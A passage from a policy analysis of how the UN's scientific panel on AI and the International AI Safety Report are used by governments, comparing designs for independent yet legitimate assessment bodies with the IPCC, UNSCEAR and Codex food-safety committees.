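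The four points record what two ambassadors observed, and no government had to accept them, so even these are not common ground in the strict sense. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency and one of the Dialogue's organisers, wrote that the Dialogue addressed the Panel's findings through discussions on four themes. But the organisers had chosen those themes before the Panel's report came out.

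Some participants in the July workshop were more positive and thought the Panel had helped extend the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead. Several partly credited the two assessments for growing agreement about AI risks across international meetings, which may be true but is hard to verify.

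Governments signed agreements on AI that summer, but outside the UN. These included the Shanghai agreement and a statement in favour of AI growth, which the United States and 34 other countries signed at a summit on supply chains in Washington. Tanner and colleagues give no evidence that either assessment influenced these texts.

### Since July

No known General Assembly resolution, law or national policy had used one of the Panel's findings by early December 2026. The clearest official plan to use the Panel's work comes from the UN. The Panel's first full annual report will inform the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet given the Dialogue a mandate to meet after that, although the Panel's members serve until 2029. If states do not extend the mandate, the Panel could lose the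 main meeting at which governments discuss its work.

Five months is a short time for a report to affect a law. California passed SB 53 eight months after the first full edition of the Safety Report and sixteen months after the interim version. By that standard, a law that used the UN Panel's findings would not be late if it passed in 2027.

### Why this can't show the effect of representation

The simplest test of whether representation matters would be to compare the states that took part in an assessment with those that did not. The Group of 77 cited the UN Panel's findings in detail, even though at least 97 of its 134 countries have no national on the Panel. The United States has two members on the Panel but apparently did not mention the findings.

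Governments seem pleased to have a national on the Panel. In June the delegates of Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil all spoke warmly of their own members. But governments without a member also praised the Panel, and the report was not yet out, so the praise doesn't show whether any government would use the report.

All known cases of governments using the Safety Report come from countries that had a nominee. The way the UK chose those countries may explain this better than the nominees do. It invited governments that were already active in AI, which are the most likely to write AI laws anyway.

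Comparing the two bodies is also hard. Governments may have used their reports differently only because the reports differ in age and scope. The Safety Report is two years older, and its list of risks is easy to adapt for a law about safety incidents. The UN Panel also covers development and inequality, which makes its report more useful in a speech about financing.

The UN Panel drew on the Safety Report, so a government with no nominee can also use the Safety Report's findings by citing the Panel. A researcher counting citations would then credit the Panel.

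A government may also reject a report for reasons unrelated to who wrote it, such as dislike of the conclusions, distrust of the UN, or opposition to international AI governance in general. Distrust of the UN probably doesn't fully explain the United States' position, since it also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report.

A better test would follow one country before and after it joined or left a process. The United States had a nominee for the Safety Report's 2025 edition and none for the next, but its policy towards international bodies also changed over that period. Any drop in how often federal agencies cite the report may therefore not be due to the lack of a nominee.

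## Which designs could secure both independence and legitimacy?

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel gives governments a vote on its text. Researchers have proposed other arrangements for AI, and two older parts of the UN system, which assess radiation and food safety, work in ways that neither AI body has tried. The designs differ mainly in the decision stages they open to governments:

| Design | Stages open to governments | Who settles the findings |
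|---|---|---|
| Broad UN report written with states (proposed in 2024) | Scope, drafting, review and approval | Scientists and governments together |
| Annual report on advanced AI (proposed in 2024) | Scope, to a limited extent | Independent academics |
| Expert report with a council of 40 states (proposed in 2025) | Appointment, approval and funding | Experts, unless two-thirds of the council overrule them |
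| UN radiation committee (since 1955) | Nomination, appointment, scope, review, approval and funding | Scientists whom member states send |
| Food safety committees (since 1956) | Scope | Independent experts |

### Two reports instead of one

In August 2024, a month before world leaders agreed to create the UN Panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could include everyone, work quickly and go into technical depth all at once. They proposed splitting the work between two reports. Their paper grew out of a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment held in July.

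In one design, the UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years. Scientists and officials would write it together, much as they do at the IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line. The negotiation would be useful in itself, because officials who had argued over the evidence would then use it in other talks and in their own ministries.

The other report would cover only the risks of advanced AI. A different organisation would publish it at least once a year, and independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions, but they would have no part in answering them. The academics could therefore attempt forecasts and scenarios, which delegates would probably fight over if they were involved.

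Splitting the work between a negotiated UN report and an annual academic report partly offsets the weakness of each. A slow UN report does less harm if the academics publish every year, and the academics need less official support if the UN report presents their findings to governments. But a government that disliked a finding in the annual report could cite softer wording in the UN report and point out that 193 states had agreed to it.

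Pouget and colleagues worried more about how closely to tie the reports together. If the annual report had to wait for the UN, or match its wording, it would lose its speed and independence. If the UN relied on the annual report as its only source on advanced AI, some states might feel excluded and reject the UN's report. They suggested looser links, such as joint events, shared advisers and a formal UN request for each year's findings. They also noted that a good report can influence the UN without any formal link, as did the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned.

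The annual report would need a permanent host. The authors rated three candidates, and described the ratings as initial indications:

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust to political disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

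The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, has the best ratings for independence and inclusion. However, it often raises money project by project, so it might struggle to guarantee a report every year. The lack of an obvious host may help explain why the Safety Report's secretariat was still in the UK in 2026.

### Was the warning about the UN right?

The UN created a panel of scientists who approve their own text, which is close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that a scientist-led process at the UN would dilute the treatment of AI's risks, because the UN must cover so many subjects. They also thought it would lack the acceptance that comes from involving governments.

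The Panel has not played down the risks so far. Its central warning was about safeguards failing to keep pace with AI, and it devoted its first brief to agents escaping human control. Tucker and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that catastrophic risk had crowded out the harms of existing systems.

But the Panel had help that Pouget and colleagues could not have counted on. Bengio co-chairs it, and its members drew on the Safety Report to describe the risks. With other leaders and without that report, the Panel might have said much less about advanced AI. This supports keeping a separate technical report, even though the UN half of the plan turned out differently.

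The fear about acceptance is harder to judge. The Group of 77 used the Panel's findings without having negotiated them, but opposing governments have not accepted any finding as common ground. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue left the Panel's central warning out of their list of agreed points. If states had helped write the report, their delegates would have had to address that warning. They might have accepted a version of it, as governments accepted the carbon budget in 2013, or deleted it.

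A jointly written report would also have had greater drawbacks than were apparent in 2024. At the IPCC's pace of five to seven years, an assessment begun in early 2026 would appear between 2031 and 2033. Since 2024, the IPCC has repeatedly failed to agree on a timetable, and the United States, whose absence most weakens the UN Panel, has announced that it is leaving the IPCC too. Pouget and colleagues acknowledged that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious. They judged that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most workable. The UN's choice is closer to that fallback than to their main proposal.

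### A council that can overrule the experts

Morse and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in a single body. Their proposal of April 2025 responded to the first draft of the UN resolution, and it would have worked as follows:

1. The General Assembly elects 40 states to a council for three years. Each region has three or four guaranteed seats, the others are open to any state, and by custom the leading AI countries always have a place.
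2. The UN's digital office proposes 15 to 20 experts and the council approves the list. Nobody who currently works for a government or a company may serve, and neither may anyone who earns significant consulting fees from them.
3. Four working groups publish their own reports during the year. The experts use these to write an annual report that includes every credible position on a disputed question.
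4. Any state on the council may add a footnote of dissent to the annual report. To change the experts' wording, the council needs a two-thirds majority.
5. The council tries to adopt the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough.

If the council cannot agree on a sentence, the experts' sentence stays, whereas the IPCC drops a sentence when governments cannot agree on it. Under the council's rule, the one or two countries that removed sentences in Berlin could only have added footnotes.

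If all 40 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 27 states, so 14 can block an amendment. The same 14 can also block adoption of the whole report, which gives them more power than the rule on amendments suggests. Suppose that Arcadia, the invented country whose welfare software makes more errors with minority-language speakers, wants that finding removed and has 13 allies. Arcadia's group needs 13 more votes to amend the text, but the other 26 states are one vote short of adopting the report. The group can therefore offer to vote for the report if the finding is removed. If 13 of the other states accept, the amendment passes.

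How much this threat is worth depends on what happens to a report that the council doesn't adopt. If the experts can publish it anyway, Arcadia's group can withhold only the council's endorsement. If the report lapses, the group can cost everyone a year's work. A lower threshold for adoption would also weaken the threat, as the third row shows:

| Rule, with all 40 states voting | Votes needed to change the text | States that can block a change | States that can block adoption |
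|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-thirds to amend and to adopt | 27 | 14 | 14 |
| Two-thirds to amend, simple majority to adopt | 27 | 14 | 20 |

The council would protect a report against a lone objector, because fourteen governments are still much harder to assemble than one. It would protect less well against a large bloc. If the council's seats matched the UN's membership, the 134 countries of the Group of 77 would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, and they would need only 27 to rewrite the report without anyone else's vote. The Group does not always vote together, as the UN Panel's appointment showed, but a Western government that already distrusted the UN would notice that the Group had enough seats to do this.

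Even then, readers would have some protection, because they could compare the experts' findings with what the council adopted. The working groups would release preliminary versions of their reports as soon as their own members approved them. Readers of the IPCC's full chapters can make a similar comparison now.

The ban on government employees could also conflict with the aim of broad representation. In many countries professors work for state universities, so a strict reading of the ban would exclude most of them, while a loose reading would admit scientists whose governments pay their salaries.

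Morse and colleagues cite the councils that govern civil aviation and nuclear energy as models. The aviation council appoints that field's expert body, and the nuclear agency's board approves updates to safety standards. Voting is a normal way to decide how strict a standard should be, but these examples offer little evidence about whether the losing side would accept a vote to change scientific findings. The UN resolution of August 2025 did not include a council of states, so nobody has tested the idea on AI.

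### The vote on a pig drug

International food standards offer some evidence on close votes, and on a design that separates voting from scientific assessment. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments agree on these standards, takes advice from four expert bodies run by the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO). Their members serve in a personal capacity for up to five years, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Science*. The oldest body, JECFA, has assessed additives, contaminants and residues of animal drugs since 1956. Its 2023 to 2027 roster has 133 experts from 34 countries, Food Safety Magazine reported. Governments can ask for an assessment, but they vote only on the standard that follows.

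In July 2012, Codex members voted on limits for residues in meat of ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. JECFA had assessed the drug in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended limits. Codex normally adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, but these limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*). Under the two-thirds rule that Morse and colleagues proposed, the limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes, 22 more than they received.

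The limits mattered because of trade. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that an international standard would help the United States and other exporters challenge countries that allowed no residues, such as China and EU members. The World Trade Organization would be much more likely to rule against a country whose rules were stricter than the standard.

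The EU, which lost the vote, did not accept the result. The Council of the EU (2012) regretted that the decision was made by a majority of two votes instead of by consensus, which it called a fundamental principle. The EU also had scientific grounds for its refusal. Its food safety authority had found too little data to propose any limit, so the EU said it could not rule out risks to health (European Commission, *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*, 2012). But the EU had banned growth promoters in 1996, long before that finding, so the finding cannot have been its original reason.

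Separating assessment from decision protected JECFA's work. Sixty-seven governments opposed the limits, but none could change the assessment behind them. Separation did not produce agreement, however, and the EU could reject the standard more easily because it had its own scientists to cite. Poorer countries often lack that option. IACM's *The role of JECFA for CCFA* (2022), a presentation on the website of a food-colour manufacturers' trade association, says that not all countries have the expertise and money to assess large numbers of hazards themselves.

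Governments that cannot alter an assessment may try to prevent it. At the same session, the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess a similar drug, zilpaterol. They said the assessment would waste time and money because they would block consensus on any limit. The American delegation, whose report the USDA (2012) published, replied that nobody should prejudge a decision before the scientists had finished. After taking legal advice, the Codex Commission added zilpaterol to its public list of substances awaiting assessment. Pressure at the scope stage usually leaves fewer traces, but it was visible here because Codex publishes this list and has criteria for adding to it.

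### Scientists sent by governments

The UN's Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) also leaves policy to others, but it gives governments a much larger part in the science. Each of its 31 member states sends a representative with a team of advisers. Outside experts draft the evaluations, and the scientists in the national delegations examine and approve them at a yearly session. The General Assembly only acknowledges the finished reports. Pouget and colleagues describe governments as reviewing the drafts without approving them, which is true of the General Assembly but not of the delegations.

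This arrangement has kept broad political support. In October 2024 a committee of the General Assembly again commended UNSCEAR without a vote. Canada's delegate said it had kept winning consensus "in an increasingly divided world", according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*. The UN also credits UNSCEAR's early reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere (UNIS Vienna). If so, the treaty is one of the clearest examples of rival powers negotiating from a shared assessment. But some historians argue that governments set up UNSCEAR partly to hold off demands for a test ban.

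Scientists sent by governments can still bring national interests with them. In 2013 UNSCEAR was finishing a report on the Fukushima nuclear accident. Molitor (2013), in *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest*, reported for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Belgium's delegates thought the draft played down the consequences and considered refusing to sign it. At an earlier session, a Belgian expert had complained in a letter that an Argentine member's roles in the nuclear industry gave him a conflict of interest, and the committee had declined to mention the letter in its minutes. This account comes mostly from the Belgian side. The committee offered to add the objections to a revised draft, and Belgium stayed on the committee. By 2024 a Belgian scientist, Sarah Baatout, was chairing it, and Belgium introduced the resolution that praised its work.

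Governments also press their views from outside. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (2020), India asked in 2019 for the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer to be re-examined. It cited four decades of research in a part of Kerala with high natural radiation, and said in the same speech that unfounded fears were turning the public against nuclear energy. In 2024 Russia objected to any study of the radiological effects of nuclear conflict. UNSCEAR can respond with evidence when a government disputes a finding, as India did, but when a government tries to keep a subject off the agenda, as Russia did, the only answer is to go ahead with the study.

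Velasco and colleagues conclude that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility". Their evidence is a set of cases that also differed in many other ways, and the lead author heads AI policy at the UN digital office that supports the new Panel. One of their own cases shows the limits of separation. More than 400 experts wrote an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008. The assessment had no regulatory power, but it criticised industrial agriculture, on which the United States, Canada and Australia relied, and all three rejected it.

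Pouget and colleagues doubted that UNSCEAR's model would suit AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions. Radiation and food also have separate bodies that turn findings into standards, so governments can take their disputes there. AI has no equivalent, though the Global Dialogue comes closest. There, the Group of 77 added its own recommendations to the Panel's findings without asking the Panel to change them. If governments started using the Panel's findings to set binding rules, the pressure on its scope and membership would probably grow, as it did at Codex.

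### Safeguards without a government vote

An assessment body can also become more trustworthy without giving governments new power over its text. Tucker and colleagues recommended several such measures to the UN Panel, most of which other bodies have tried.

Publishing disagreement prevents a panel from presenting a compromise as a consensus. FAO's *Food safety and quality* lists minority opinions among the FAO and WHO's principles for scientific advice. At the IPCC, review editors who did not write a chapter check that it reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). But publishing disagreement also rewards anyone who can manufacture a dispute, so someone has to judge which positions are credible. If dissenting members signed a note beside the relevant sentence and gave their reasons, readers could make part of that judgement themselves. Such a note would also suit members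 with a narrow objection better than the UN Panel's statement at the end of the report.

**Confidence ratings.** The IPCC gives ordinary words fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Readers can then tell a well-supported finding from a guess, and a government that wants to weaken a claim has to argue about the evidence instead of just adding "may". The method suits AI less well. Researchers can put a probability on sea-level rise because they have physical models and long records, but they have neither for the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Giving a probability for that could suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A simpler scale could rate how much evidence there is, how far experts agree, and whether the evidence comes from the company that built the system.

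An assessment body could publish its review comments along with its replies. The IPCC has long kept its review comments in an open archive. By 2002 its procedures required it to do so for at least five years after each report, according to the National Academies' *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002). Crippa and Bayer's study relied on such records, which neither AI body publishes. A government could still press for a change, but publication would make an unjustified one embarrassing for both the government and the assessment body. The main drawback is the time this takes. Governments alone can send thousands of comments on a summary, and the UN Panel had only four months for its whole preliminary report. The Panel could start with its thematic briefs, which are short enough for a two-week review.

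Pooled funding prevents donors from supporting only the work they like, provided they cannot earmark their contributions. This condition can easily fail, as it did at UNSCEAR. In 2019 its chair thanked Japan for a substantial payment into the general trust fund towards an updated report on the Fukushima accident. A donor who can give for a particular report is earmarking, even if the money goes into a common fund. Nothing suggests that the payment changed the findings, and three earlier reviews had already confirmed the main conclusions of the 2013 report. Argentina told the General Assembly in 2024 that voluntary funding could affect the committee's independence.

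Funding from the UN's regular budget avoids donor influence but has proved unreliable. Physics Today's *Radiation assessment at risk* reports that UNSCEAR's allowance for outside consultants fell from $180,000 to $52,000 in about ten years, and that the UN then halved it for 2002–03. In 2024 the committee reported that it lacked the resources to start three evaluations it had planned to begin by then. A body free of donor influence may therefore be unable to do much of its work. Donor payments committed several years in advance would reduce both problems, because a donor could not react to one report by cancelling the money for the next.

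**Trusted intermediaries.** Assessors depend on data that AI companies can withhold. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as a national AI safety institute, could collect this data under agreed rules, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. This would save scientists from negotiating with each company, but they would have to trust the intermediary's decisions about what to leave out. A government institute might have its own reasons for withholding data.

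### Disclose, step aside or stay out

Rules on conflicts of interest range from private disclosure to outright exclusion. Tucker and colleagues compare three international and European bodies, and the EU's AI Act adds a stricter model:

| Body | Rule | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors disclose interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them | Readers have to trust the committee |
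| World Health Organization | Experts' interests come out before meetings and reports | Readers still need to know who stepped aside |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search the experts' disclosure forms | A conflict can be public and still affect the advice |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | Experts must be independent of every AI provider | The panel loses people who have inside knowledge |

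The UN Panel is closest to the IPCC, since its members disclose their interests but the public cannot see the disclosures. Unlike the IPCC, it has no known standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the medicines agency's approach.

Publication was not enough for the medicines agency. In March 2024 a drug company won a case at the EU's highest court because the experts behind a decision were not objectively impartial. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group to the European Commission, used the case to argue that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. The group thought the EU had enough qualified academics without conflicts to fill its AI panel, and proposed that experts with conflicts sit on a separate advisory forum.

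The EU has a particular reason to be strict, because its panel helps to enforce the AI Act and may examine companies' documents. A biased expert could give a company grounds to have a decision overturned in court, whereas the UN Panel makes no decisions that a court could overturn. If the EU's test were applied to the UN Panel, it would exclude at least the members who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and the Panel would lose much of its direct experience of building large models.

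Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise that would keep company employees off the main committee but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. Their share of a group, 15% to 20%, would be about the same as the industry share of the UN Panel, but these employees would have no vote on the annual report. The body could still use their knowledge without giving them much control. The rule would do little about academics who depend on company grants, a form of influence that the ICCL considers widespread.

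Recusal is a milder remedy, because members stay on the panel but withdraw when their employer has a stake. For the UN Panel's brief on OpenAI, the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta would have answered colleagues' factual questions and left the drafting to others. The Panel could easily publish who withdrew. But AI companies have a stake in nearly every subject it covers, so a broad rule could keep these members from drafting most of the time, while a narrow one might miss important conflicts.

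### Paying experts to take part

Support for experts from poorer countries could improve both the evidence and governments' trust, since unpaid work, such as serving on the UN Panel, favours people whose employers can spare them. The Group of 77 requested fellowships and training, but these were more about learning to take part than being paid for it.

UNSCEAR gives a small indication of what travel funding can do. The UN will pay for one representative from each member state to attend the yearly session. In 2019, 25 of the 27 members attended. Mexico and Sudan sent nobody, and the chair had to remind members that they could claim the money. Paying for travel does not reduce the weeks of reading before a meeting or provide a colleague at home to share the work. For the UN Panel, paying for a research assistant in Pretoria or Manila might help more than paying for another trip to Madrid.

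Payment also creates a new dependence. The UN resolution does not rule out reappointment, so a member who relies on a stipend has a reason to please whoever decides whether to reappoint them. Limiting members to one fixed term would remove that incentive, but the Panel would lose its experienced members every three years.
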